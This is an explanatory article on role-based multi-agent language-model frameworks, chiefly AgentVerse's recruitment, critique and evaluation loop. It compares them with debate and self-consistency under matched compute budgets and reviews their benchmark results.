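# Role-based multi-agent frameworks for language models: expert recruitment, critique rounds and stopping rules

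## What these frameworks are and what they must be compared with

A role-based multi-agent framework is a program that runs several copies of a language model on one problem. The program gives each copy a role, such as architect, programmer or tester, and passes text between the copies so that they propose a solution, criticise it and revise it until they agree or reach a limit. In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), one copy of the model also writes the role descriptions for the others.

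Chen and colleagues based their design on research on human groups, including findings that diverse teams perform better across different tasks. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) is based instead on *The Society of Mind*, the 1980s book in which computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as made up of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. Its method has no roles. Several copies of one model answer a question separately, read each other's answers and answer again, a procedure that researchers now call debate.

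The effect of the discussion itself is hard to isolate, because a group of agents uses more computation than one call to the same model, and extra computation tends to help however it is used.

### Calls, tokens and agents

A language model receives a prompt from a program and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Tran and Kiela (2026) estimate ten tokens for every seven words in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. One prompt and its continuation make up a call. The model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different calls. The model keeps nothing between calls, so to continue a conversation, the program has to send the earlier text again and the model has to process it again.

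Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, in what are called thinking tokens, before they answer. Users often cannot see these tokens, but according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, they still take up room in the context window (the limit on how much text the model can handle at once), and OpenAI charges for them.

An agent is a language model called with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, sometimes with tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent as a reasoning policy (the model), a set of possible actions (the tool calls), a memory, and a function that maps the history to the next action. By this definition, a model that rereads and corrects its own work is still one agent because it uses one loop and one memory, whereas a second agent would need its own memory. Anthropic's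 *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code.

A role prompt tells an agent what role to play. One arrangement that Tran and Kiela tested sends the same question to a Solver, a Fact Extractor that lists the key entities and constraints, a Skeptic that looks for pitfalls, and a Second Solver. All four are the same model, and the Skeptic differs from the Solver only in a few lines of instructions.

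Discussion, too, consists of copying text from one prompt into another. Du and colleagues give an example in which two agents count the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the right total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent set up a wrong equation and answered 225, while the other answered 595. The program then pasted each agent's solution into the other's next prompt and asked for an updated response. The first agent now had the rubies right but subtracted 35 from the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 after one more exchange.

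### Chain of thought and self-consistency

Most of the baselines use one of two single-model techniques. One is chain of thought, in which a single call produces step-by-step reasoning before the answer. For example, if asked how many cars are in a car park after 2 join the 3 already there, the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" before its answer, where it might otherwise write only "5".

Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, runs that same call several times and takes the most common answer. Suppose a farmer collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. Five samples might come back as 18, 26, 18, 24 and 18 dollars. The 26 comes from forgetting the baking, the 24 from forgetting breakfast. Three samples agree on 18, so 18 is the answer. In symbols, with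 $m$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator equals 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The reasoning drops out and only the final answers count. With 40 samples per question, this raised the score of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on a standard set of grade-school word problems.

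Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong on a question. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) treats each question as having a fixed probability of a correct answer. If that probability is above one half, the chance of a correct majority tends to 1 as samples accumulate, and below one half it tends to 0. Five independent samples turn a 60 per cent chance into about 68 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance into about 32. The one-half threshold assumes that all the wrong samples give the same answer. When they give different answers, the correct one needs only to be the most common, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it can then still win the vote even if the model is right only 30 per cent of the time.

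Wang, Wei and colleagues state that the method works only when answers come from a fixed set, so that two of them can match. It cannot choose among five business plans by majority vote, for example.

### Why beating one call proves little

A debate of three agents over two rounds takes six calls, and adding a recruiter to write the roles and an evaluator to judge the result takes more. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an account of its own product, Anthropic reported that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in scores. Anthropic's later guide estimates that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context across agents, send messages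 between them and summarise results at each handover.

On grade-school mathematics, Du and colleagues found that a single call scored 77 per cent, a vote among agents that answered separately scored 81, and debate scored 85. Half of the gain therefore appeared without any agent reading another's work. The other half is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of around 4 points. Their debate also used twice as many calls as a three-way vote needs.

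A fair test therefore gives the single model the same compute as the group. One of several ways to use that compute is a longer call. Tran and Kiela give one call the full thinking-token limit and divide the same limit among the group's members. Because a model may stop far below the limit, they added a "longer thinking" version whose prompt asks the model to identify ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations and pick the most likely one before it answers. This mainly helped Google's Gemini models.

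Most budget-conscious studies compare multi-agent frameworks with a vote among independent samples. When answers cannot match, a judge picks one of the samples instead. Papers disagree on whether to call these methods multi-agent. Tran and Kiela count several independent workers plus a judge as a multi-agent system, and Du and colleagues label their plain vote "Multi-Agent (Majority)". Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, count voting among samples as a single-agent method. A claim that "multi-agent systems win" can therefore rest on a method in which no agent reads another's output.

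The remaining baseline is a single agent that solves the problem, criticises its own solution and rewrites it. This is the closest baseline to a solver with reviewers, which differs only in giving the reviewers separate contexts and role prompts. Wunderlich and colleagues found that on a broad multiple-choice exam, self-revision scored lower than a single chain-of-thought call and cost more, so beating only a self-revising agent is weak evidence that a framework helps.

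Either method can do better when their budgets are matched. Self-consistency usually beat debate in tests by Wang, Jain and colleagues, but debate narrowly won in tests by Wunderlich and colleagues.

### Units of compute

"The same compute" can mean the same number of calls, total tokens, thinking tokens or iterations, the same cost, or the same waiting time. Systems matched on one of these measures can differ on the others, sometimes by a lot.

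This example assumes a question of 500 tokens and a model that writes 500 tokens per answer, including reasoning. Three agents debate for two rounds, and in the second round each one reads the question and all three first-round answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of 8 dollars per million tokens read and 40 dollars per million written. The waiting time assumes the model writes 100 tokens per second and excludes the time it spends reading.

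| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total tokens | Price (cents) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 3 agents, 2 rounds | 6 | 7,500 | 3,000 | 10,500 | 18.0 | 10 s |
| 6 samples and a vote | 6 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 14.4 | 5 s |
| 10 samples and a vote | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 24.0 | 5 s |
| One long call | 1 | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 12.4 | 30 s |

A vote over six samples uses the same number of calls and writes the same number of tokens as the debate, but the debate uses 75 per cent more tokens in total. With ten samples, the total token counts are roughly equal, but the vote costs a third more than the debate. The long call costs the least and is by far the slowest.

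Calls are the easiest unit to fix beforehand and the most flattering to a discussion. Wang, Jain and colleagues set 20 samples against a debate of 6 agents over 3 rounds, which makes 18 calls. If $n$ agents debate for $r$ rounds and each rereads everything said so far, with a question of $q$ tokens and answers of $a$ tokens, the group reads

$$nrq + n^2 a\,\frac{r(r-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of agents and nearly the square of the number of rounds. At 500 tokens apiece, the 18 calls consume 72,000 tokens and the 20 samples 20,000.

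For this reason Wang, Jain and colleagues prefer to count total tokens, $n_I + n_O$ (input plus output), rather than calls. They also calculate cost in money as $\alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$, where the coefficients are the provider's prices, and note that the two measures agree when the prices are equal. At the Fable 5.2 prices, output costs five times as much as input, so a count of total tokens overstates the cost of rereading. Rereading stored text costs even less, 20 cents per million tokens, which favours long discussions that resend the same material. Sampling also costs less if the provider charges only once for a question shared by all samples. The six samples in the table then cost 12.4 cents, the same as the long call.

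A count of thinking tokens excludes the prompt and the final answer, and therefore everything an agent reads from other agents. Providers bill for these tokens too. In an example from the OpenAI developer forum post *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. Systems with the same cap on thinking tokens can also use different amounts. Under a shared cap of 10,000, Tran and Kiela's single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and their debate used 4,061, on the same questions with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-30B. This difference favours the group, so under such a cap a win for the single agent is stronger evidence and a win for the group is weaker evidence.

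Token counts can also be unreliable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same 10,000 cap, Google's interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens per question, while the visible reasoning came to roughly 359. Tran and Kiela concluded that they could match only the requested budget for Gemini.

Budgets are often counted in iterations when an agent works with tools, since it acts, sees the result and acts again. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of programs written together with proofs of their correctness, distinguishes between extending a single agent's budget with more turns in one attempt and with more independent attempts. Neither a turn nor an attempt uses a fixed number of tokens. In a group, one outer iteration may include recruitment, a discussion among four agents and an evaluation, perhaps a dozen model calls in total, so a group and a single agent given ten iterations each can differ tenfold in the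 number of calls they make.

Waiting time depends on how much work can run in parallel. Independent samples can all run at once, whereas each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running sub-agents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent, but in its 2026 guide that groups often take longer overall than a single agent. These findings are consistent because the 90 per cent compares a group working in parallel with the same group working in sequence, and a single agent usually does less work than a group. Wunderlich and colleagues instead estimate the computing time per task, including the time spent moving the model's weights out of memory, which other studies tend to ignore.

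Even when a single agent and a group use the same number of tokens, their prompts still differ in length. A single agent builds up a long record over a long task, and models tend to make more mistakes as the record grows. A fresh agent starts with a short record but may lose information in the handover. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) traces much of the disagreement in the field to differences in what each comparison holds equal. Proofs that favour the single agent assume that its accuracy does not fall as its context fills. A proof by Tang and colleagues that favours groups allows the group several calls at every step but the single agent only one.

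### Kinds of evidence

Framework developers publish benchmark scores for their own systems, often compared with a single chain-of-thought call. Other researchers change one component, such as the assigned roles, the number of agents and rounds, or the stopping rule, and measure the effect on the score. Theorists work out what dividing a problem among agents could gain or lose in principle. Other studies compare a group of agents with a single model on the same budget, first on questions with short answers and then on tasks that need tools and many steps. Records of real runs and deployed systems document failures and costs, but usually lack a single-agent control.

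## How AgentVerse recruits, discusses, executes and evaluates

AgentVerse solves a problem in four stages. A recruiter writes role descriptions for a team of agents, the team discusses the problem and settles on a solution, the agents or the program carry it out, and an evaluator judges the result. If the result fails, the evaluator's comments go back to the recruiter and the stages start again. Chen and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Tencent, ran this loop on OpenAI's 2023 models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They published the prompts for five of their tasks, which include many details missing from the general description, such as what a reviewer must do before it may agree.

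Chen and colleagues write the loop as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action moves a system from one state to another and earns a reward. One outer iteration, meaning one full pass through the stages, has four steps:

$$\mathcal{M} = M_r(g), \qquad A = f(\{a_{m_i}\}_i)\ \text{ or }\ A = a^*_k, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{T}(s_{\text{old}}, A), \qquad r = \mathcal{R}(s_{\text{new}}, g).$$

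The recruiter $M_r$ turns the goal $g$ into a group of agents $\mathcal{M}$. The group reaches a decision $A$, which takes one of two forms depending on how the discussion works. Carrying out $A$ moves the environment from $s_{\text{old}}$ to $s_{\text{new}}$, and the evaluator $\mathcal{R}$ compares the new state with the goal and returns feedback $r$. This feedback is written advice, whereas the reward in an ordinary Markov decision process is a number that an algorithm tries to maximise. The notation therefore labels the stages without any guarantee of how well they work.

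### Recruitment

In most earlier frameworks a person wrote the roles by hand, which requires knowing the task in advance. In AgentVerse a model writes them. For code completion, the recruiter's prompt contains the problem, the role of group leader and a request for "a small group of experts with diverse identity". The prompt also specifies the number of experts, which the program takes from its settings. The reply must list only the descriptions, without reasons. In the released code, a run stops with an error if the recruiter names too few experts, and the program ignores any extra ones.

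All five published recruiter prompts, even the one for grade-school mathematics, use an electrical engineer, an economist and a lawyer to illustrate the format. These examples may influence which experts the recruiter picks. In one published run, a group advised on building a compressed hydrogen storage station in Ohio. The first team was a chemical engineer, a civil engineer and an environmental scientist. After one round of feedback, the recruiter named a chemical engineer, an economist and a lawyer. The evaluator had asked for more attention to costs and for experts in advanced materials, which would explain the economist and the chemical engineer's new speciality. The part of the advice that Chen and colleagues reproduce does not mention law. Their paper omits the recruiter's prompt for consulting tasks, so the overlap only suggests that the examples influenced the choice.

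Chen and colleagues present changing the team between iterations as their advance over frameworks with fixed roles. From the second iteration on, the recruiter $M_r$ considers the feedback $r$ as well as the goal $g$, so the group is in effect $M_r(g, r)$. The published prompts do this only for tool tasks, where the recruiter's prompt has a slot for the evaluator's advice. The recruiter prompts for dialogue, mathematics, code and constrained writing contain only the problem and the number of experts, so any change in the team between rounds comes from random sampling. In the main program that the project's own account, AgentVerse, posted on Hugging Face, the discussion stage of each new iteration still receives the previous solution and the evaluator's advice. The code also has a setting that recruits once and keeps the same team for the rest of the run.

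Fewer agents receive recruited roles than the general description of AgentVerse suggests. In the published prompts for dialogue, mathematics, code and constrained writing, each reviewer's prompt has a slot for its role description, but the solver's prompt has none. The mathematics solver, for example, receives the problem, its previous solution and the criticisms. If the program used these prompts unchanged, the recruited expertise could shape the criticism on these four benchmarks but not the first draft.

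Chen and colleagues skipped recruitment for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft objects, because game teams usually keep the same members throughout. They gave every agent the same role, "an experienced Minecraft player".

### Vertical and horizontal discussion

In the vertical structure, one agent, the solver $m^*$, writes a first solution $a^*_0$. The other agents review it, the solver revises it into $a^*_1$, and this repeats until the reviewers agree or the number of revisions reaches a limit. The group's decision is the solver's last version, $A = a^*_k$, where $k$ is the number of revisions. In the published prompts for mathematics, code and constrained writing, a reviewer's prompt includes the current solution but not the other reviewers' comments, so the reviewers do not argue with one another. In the debates of Du and colleagues, by contrast, every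 agent keeps its own answer and reads everyone else's.

In the horizontal structure the agents are equals. They speak in a fixed order, each agent $m_i$ contributes a decision $a_{m_i}$, and a function $f$ merges the decisions into $A$. The function may summarize them or combine separate answers in some other way. For tool tasks, an additional agent reads the finished conversation and lists each participant's sub-task. Its prompt requires every sub-task to be specific, self-contained and free of pronouns that refer back to the conversation, because each agent's prompt in the next stage contains the overall problem and its own sub-task but no transcript of the discussion.

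Chen and colleagues recommend the vertical structure when the group needs a single refined answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the horizontal structure when agents' contributions can be combined, as in consulting, or when agents have to divide the work, as in tool use. They assigned a structure to each task by judgement, and their benchmark tables do not compare the two on the same task. Their worked runs use the horizontal structure for one consulting task, the hydrogen station, and the vertical structure for another, a staff orientation programme, so the type of task does not strictly determine the structure.

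| Task | Structure | Agents | Signal of agreement | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Vertical | 4 | "Action: Agree" | Eight scores, each 0 to 9 |
| Code completion | Vertical | 4 | "[Agree]" | 0 or 1 |
| Writing with required words | Vertical | 4 | "[Agree]" | 0 or 1 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Vertical | 2 | "[Agree]" | 0 or 1 |
| Tasks with web search and other tools | Horizontal | 2 or 3 | "[END]" | 0 or 1 |
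| Minecraft | Horizontal | 3 in the bookshelf run | "[END]" | Inventory and list of finished sub-tasks |

### How much an agreement token shows

AgentVerse uses a fixed piece of text in an agent's reply as the signal to end a discussion early. The text is the agent's own report of its view, and how useful that report is depends on what the prompt requires the agent to do first.

The mathematics reviewer has the most demanding instructions. It must check and criticise the solution, work out its own step by step, and put its final number in a box. It may add "[Agree]" only if that number equals the solver's. This comes close to drawing a second sample and comparing answers, but the reviewer comes from the same model and has already read the solver's reasoning, so its answer is not independent in the way that self-consistency requires. The program could compare the two boxed numbers itself.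 Because it relies on the token instead, a reviewer can write "[Agree]" beneath a different number or omit it beneath the same one.

The instructions to the code reviewer conflict. One rule requires criticism followed by a corrected solution, and another allows only Python code in the response. Any criticism has to go into code comments, or the solver has to infer it by comparing the reviewer's version with its own. The reviewer is told to add "[Agree]" if the code is correct, but it cannot run the code. For constrained writing, the reviewer agrees if the paragraph contains all the given words, which a few lines of code could check. AgentVerse runs such a check, but only after the discussion.

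In AgentVerse, it is easier for a reviewer to agree with a dialogue reply than to disagree. A reviewer that finds the reply "perfect" writes "Action: Agree" and must not give a reason, while one that disagrees must explain why. An agreement therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the reply.

"[END]" is weaker still, because a single agent can use it to end the discussion for everyone. The tool-task prompt permits it only when all members have spoken and agreed on the assignments, but the agent that writes it decides whether they have. The evaluator's prompt later describes the sub-tasks as the group's consensus, even if the discussion ended because it reached a limit.

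One published run shows that a reviewer who answers "[Agree]" may still ask for changes later. The solver, acting as a chief executive, had to plan a three-day orientation for new engineers, and the reviewers were a software engineer, a human resources specialist and a project manager. In the second outer iteration, two reviewers accepted the first draft. The third asked for a session on the company's mission, more hands-on coding, and a feedback session on the last day, which the draft already contained. After the solver revised the plan, both reviewers that had agreed asked for further additions, including a session on workplace culture and a team-building activity. The solver added these but dropped the session on the mission. In the next round, one reviewer asked for that session again, while the other two agreed once more. The discussion did not stop when two of the three agreed, so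 the program evidently required a unanimous verdict.

Unanimity has a cost that grows with the number of reviewers. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly objects to a correct draft with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $R$ reviewers objects is

$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

With $p = 0.1$, one reviewer forces a needless revision 10 per cent of the time and three reviewers do so 27 per cent of the time. But a wrong draft has to get past every reviewer, and if each misses an error half the time, all three miss it only 12.5 per cent of the time. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which brings both figures for three reviewers closer to those for one.

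A needless objection wastes only a few calls if the solver keeps its answer, but the group loses a correct answer if the solver accepts the objection. Chen and colleagues traced roughly 10 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics errors to an agent that began with the right answer and abandoned it after wrong feedback. They did not see this pattern with GPT-4.

### Execution

The execution stage varies widely by task. A mathematics answer or dialogue reply requires no action, so the evaluator judges the text. For constrained writing, the program checks which of the 20 required concepts are missing from the paragraph and passes the list on as the new state of the environment.

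For code completion with GPT-4, another agent writes unit tests, which are short programs that call the function and check its output. AgentVerse runs the tests and sends the results to the evaluator. No other step in the coding loop runs the solution, and Chen and colleagues describe this testing step only for GPT-4. Because the same model writes the code and the tests, it can misread the problem the same way in both, and wrong code can then pass.

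In tool tasks, each agent works on its own sub-task with a web search, a browser, a code interpreter and sometimes a special service such as weather data. It follows the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a short thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. After at most 10 steps, the agent must submit a conclusion and mark its sub-task as finished or pending. The prompt shows the agent which step it has reached.

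The Minecraft agents pass their assignments to Voyager, an existing system for playing the game. Voyager breaks an assignment into smaller goals. To kill three cows, for example, it may first collect wood, then make planks, a stick, a crafting table and a wooden sword. Execution ends when an agent completes its assignment or when all agents have used five attempts.

### Evaluation

The evaluator is normally another copy of the same model, although Chen and colleagues allow a human in its place. Its prompt describes it as an experienced teacher or code reviewer and asks it to judge the solution and give advice, without an answer key. In mathematics it reads the problem and the final solution and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, so the model that produced the solution is also judging it. In coding the evaluator is also supposed to receive the test results, and in constrained writing the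 list of missing words, which would give it more evidence to judge by. The published evaluator prompts for these two tasks have no separate slot for that information, and the paper does not explain how the program inserted it.

The dialogue evaluator scores a reply from 0 to 9 on eight qualities, including relevance, fluency and how interesting it is. In the released code, a result passes if the evaluator returns "true" or if every score is at least 8, and a programmer noted beside the rule that the 8 is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues print the second evaluation of the hydrogen project twice, with a novelty score of 8 in the body of the paper and 7 in the appendix. Under the released rule, that one-point difference would decide whether the run ends or another iteration starts.

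Feedback works best when the evaluator can identify something missing. In one tool task, a user asked for the rules of the 24-Point Game, an arithmetic puzzle, along with a tested program that solves it and some similar games. Two agents split the work, but neither reported any similar games in the first iteration, so the evaluator noted the gap and marked the task as pending. In the second iteration, one agent searched for similar games while the other tested the program further, and the evaluator accepted the result. In tool tasks, the evaluator also writes the final answer to the user from the agents' results.

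A high score is less informative about faults that nobody has pointed out. In another published run, four agents built a calculator with buttons and a display. One reviewer warned that the first draft used Python's `eval` function, which runs whatever text it receives as code. Others asked for coloured buttons and a delete key. The final program has both and still calls `eval`, though its read-only display and keyboard filter let only digits and arithmetic signs through. Pressing "=" while the display is empty also raises an uncaught error, because the code looks up the last character on the display before it reaches the lines that handle errors. The evaluator gave this program 9 each for robustness, completeness, functionality and readability.

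If no result passes evaluation, the loop runs until it reaches its limit. The main program then returns the latest solution, even if the evaluator scored an earlier one higher.

### Agent counts and limits

For dialogue, code and constrained writing, AgentVerse uses one solver and three reviewers, since its code creates one reviewer fewer than the number of agents in the settings. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues used one solver and one reviewer, after noticing that additional reviewers made wrong criticism more likely and that the solver then produced wrong answers. Four of the ten tool tasks had two agents and six had three. The paper gives no agent count for its logic puzzles.

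Chen and colleagues state that the number of experts is "pre-defined by us for each task" and that they are looking for a way to automate the choice. The recruiter decides who is on the team but not how large it is, so a person still has to know enough about the task to set the size. For mathematics, the researchers learned what size to use by watching larger groups fail on the same kind of problem, and a user with a new task would not have that experience.

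The paper specifies the 10 tool steps and the five Minecraft attempts, but not how many critique rounds or outer iterations its benchmark runs allowed. OpenBMB (2023), the organisation that hosts the code, keeps these limits in a settings file for each task, sometimes with separate files for different models, so a limit from one task may not apply to another. The project's listing by AgentVerse has eight task folders, including ones for code completion, mathematics, logic puzzles and the calculator.

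The defaults in the code are a poor guide to the round limits because they are inconsistent. When a settings file gives no value for `max_rounds`, the main program sets it to 3, but the check that ends the outer loop reads a different variable, `max_turn`, which defaults to 10. A settings file that left out both would therefore appear to allow ten outer iterations, not three. For critique rounds, the best evidence in the paper is its two worked consulting runs with groups. Every outer iteration shown in them has exactly three rounds of discussion, including the one in which two of three reviewers agreed twice, which suggests a limit of three for those tasks.

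The missing limits matter because they determine how much compute a run can use. The released program calculates each run's total cost in dollars and writes it to the result file, but the paper's benchmark tables list only scores.

### One coding problem, call by call

The invented run below shows how the calls add up. One solver and three reviewers work to complete a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list.

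The recruiter names a Python developer, an algorithms specialist, a software tester and a mathematics teacher. The developer becomes the solver, and its first draft sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. For the list 3, 5, 5 this gives 5, but the right answer is 3. The specialist and the tester point out the problem, while the teacher writes "[Agree]". The verdict is not unanimous, so the solver revises the function to remove duplicates before sorting.

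The new draft handles 3, 5, 5 correctly but crashes on 7, 7, because only one number remains after it removes the duplicates. The tester objects and the other two agree. The solver then adds a check that returns nothing when the list has fewer than two distinct numbers. All three reviewers write "[Agree]", the evaluator outputs 1, and the third draft becomes the final answer.

| Step | Calls | Running total |
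|---|---|---|
| The recruiter names four experts | 1 | 1 |
| First draft and three reviews | 4 | 5 |
| Second draft and three reviews | 4 | 9 |
| Third draft and three reviews | 4 | 13 |
| The evaluator accepts the function | 1 | 14 |

In general, if every draft goes to $R$ reviewers and the solver revises it $k$ times, there are $k+1$ drafts, and each one takes a solver call and $R$ reviewer calls. With one call each for the recruiter and the evaluator, an outer iteration costs

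$$2 + (k+1)(R+1)$$

calls. With three reviewers this gives 6 calls when all of them agree at once and 14 after two revisions. The agent that writes unit tests for GPT-4 adds one more to each figure. With the single reviewer that AgentVerse uses for mathematics, the cost is 4 calls for immediate agreement and 8 after two revisions. A rejection by the evaluator adds another outer iteration, so two iterations like the one in the table would take 28 calls.

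The reviewers' calls also take considerable compute, because the code prompt asks every reviewer for a complete corrected solution. The 14 calls in the example therefore produce up to 12 full versions of the same short function, three from the solver and nine from reviewers.

The formula includes reviews of every draft, but in the orientation run the reviewers did not see the last draft of each iteration. In the first outer iteration, the solver wrote four drafts. Three reviewers each commented on the first three, and the fourth went directly to the evaluator. With the recruiter and the evaluator, that makes 15 calls, whereas the formula gives 18 for three revisions. The second iteration followed the same pattern, bringing the total to 30 calls. Between the two iterations, the evaluator's scores for detail and novelty rose by one point each, while those for comprehensiveness and feasibility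 stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues also ran the orientation task with a single agent in the discussion stage, keeping the recruiter and evaluator but removing the reviewers. Each iteration then takes 3 calls. The three iterations they show all scored one point below the group's first result on each of the four scales. In this run, the group's advantage appeared within its first 15 calls, while the single agent used 9 calls over its three iterations. That advantage is based on scores from the same kind of evaluator.

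Tasks that use tools can take far more model calls. With three agents, an outer iteration needs one call for the recruiter, at least three for the discussion, one for the list of sub-tasks and one for the evaluator. If every agent also uses all ten of its tool steps, at one call per step, the total is at least 36 calls. If the evaluator marks the task as pending, the agents start again with another ten steps each.

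## What the builders of the frameworks measured

The builders of multi-agent frameworks produced the first evidence for them. In 2023 they tested their systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, usually against one call to the same model. Those models wrote no hidden reasoning before answering, so a second call could add a check that many current models do within one call. The size of the 2023 gains may therefore not carry over to current models. The test designs are still useful, especially that of AgentVerse, which included a condition that helps separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the rest of the framework.

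### AgentVerse's three conditions

Chen and colleagues compared three conditions. CoT is a single chain-of-thought agent. Solo runs the AgentVerse loop with its recruiter, execution stage and evaluator, but puts only one agent in the discussion stage. Group runs the same loop with several agents. The difference between CoT and Solo measures what the loop adds, and the difference between Solo and Group measures what the other agents add.

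Chen and colleagues used five benchmarks. For dialogue, GPT-4 compares the system's reply with one written by a person, and the score is how often the system wins. For constrained writing, the score is the average share of 20 required concepts that appear in the paragraph. The mathematics problems are the English part of MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems. The logic puzzles ask for a conclusion that follows from a list of clues. For code, HumanEval has 164 descriptions of Python functions, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. They left GPT-3.5 out of the logic puzzles because it struggled with them in early trials.

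| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 CoT | GPT-3.5 Solo | GPT-3.5 Group | GPT-4 CoT | GPT-4 Solo | GPT-4 Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Constrained writing | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

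### Most of the gain comes before any discussion

With GPT-4, scores rise more from CoT to Solo than from Solo to Group on every benchmark except dialogue. On HumanEval, the loop adds 3.7 points and the extra agents add 1.8. On the logic puzzles, they add 4.5 and 2.5 points, respectively.

Recruitment is an unlikely cause of the Solo gain, since the published solver prompts for most of these tasks have no place for a role description. The evaluator is a more likely cause, because it can send a bad answer back for another attempt, and on two benchmarks it receives information that a single call never gets. In constrained writing, the program lists the missing concepts, which are what the benchmark counts. With this help, GPT-3.5 went from about 15 of the 20 concepts to nearly 19, and adding reviewers then lowered the score slightly. On HumanEval, the GPT-4 evaluator receives unit-test results,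 which a single programmer with a test runner could also use. Solo still gained on the logic puzzles, which have no such outside check, so a second look by the same model seems to have helped by itself.

The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the benchmarks are small. On HumanEval's 164 problems, GPT-4 solved 137 with one call (CoT), 143 with Solo and 146 with Group, so the discussion added three problems. Suppose Group solved three problems that Solo missed and lost none. If the extra agents made no real difference, each of those three problems would have been equally likely to go either way, and all three would have favored the same setup one time in four. If Group also lost some problems that Solo had solved, the evidence is weaker still. By the same reasoning, the chance for the six-problem gap between CoT and Solo is one in 32 at best, so there is stronger evidence for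 the loop than for the discussion.

Repeated runs of one model can differ by about as much as AgentVerse gained over its baseline. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) ran the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues also used, five times on HumanEval under each of three setups. In one setup, the scores ranged from 78.7 to 82.9 per cent. The choice of setup mattered more. Plain calls averaged 72.4 per cent, and adding a small routine that extracts the code from the reply raised the average to 81.2. GPT-3.5 averaged between 34.6 and 57.7 in these tests, while Chen and colleagues got 73.8 from the same version with a chain-of-thought prompt. The choice of baseline can therefore change its score by more points than AgentVerse gained.

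### Mathematics, and the cost of bad criticism

Chen and colleagues write that Solo and Group "consistently outperform the standalone CoT agent", whichever model they use, but their table does not support this. With GPT-4, Group and CoT both score 95.2 in mathematics, and with GPT-3.5, Solo scores half a point below CoT in dialogue. The version published at ICLR 2024 contains the same sentence and the same scores.

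On the 250 English problems in MGSM, GPT-4 solved 238 with one call, 240 with Solo and 238 with Group. It missed only 12 with one call, which left little room for improvement. GPT-3.5 had more room, and solved 201, 206 and 202. Its score rose by five with the loop in Solo and fell by four when Group added a reviewer.

Agents giving up right answers after wrong criticism could account for this loss. Such reversals made up roughly 10 per cent of GPT-3.5's 48 errors in the Group setting, or about five problems, which is slightly more than the whole gap between Solo and Group. Chen and colleagues do not report how often criticism corrected a wrong answer, though the count suggests that it happened too rarely to make up for the losses. GPT-4's group solved two fewer problems than Solo even without such reversals.

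Discussion did best on the dialogue task with GPT-3.5, where Group scored 4 points above Solo. The preference score may reward fuller or more polished replies, which reviewers tend to ask for, and the task has no facts that would show a suggestion to be wrong. The logic puzzles are more interesting because they have right answers. All three scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a set of 200 puzzles. On a set of that size, Group's lead over Solo is five puzzles.

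Chen and colleagues concede that the group has no clear advantage over Solo on the four benchmarks other than code. They blame the narrow scope of the scores and point to their worked examples, such as the advice on a hydrogen storage station in Ohio. There, the evaluator at first scored the single agent one point higher for novelty. After a second iteration, the group scored one point higher for feasibility. The paper prints two conflicting scores for novelty in that iteration, so the group either led by one point or tied. The group's advice is more specific (it includes checking the soil under the tanks, for example), and a reader may well prefer it, but one example cannot show how often this happens.

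### What the scores leave out

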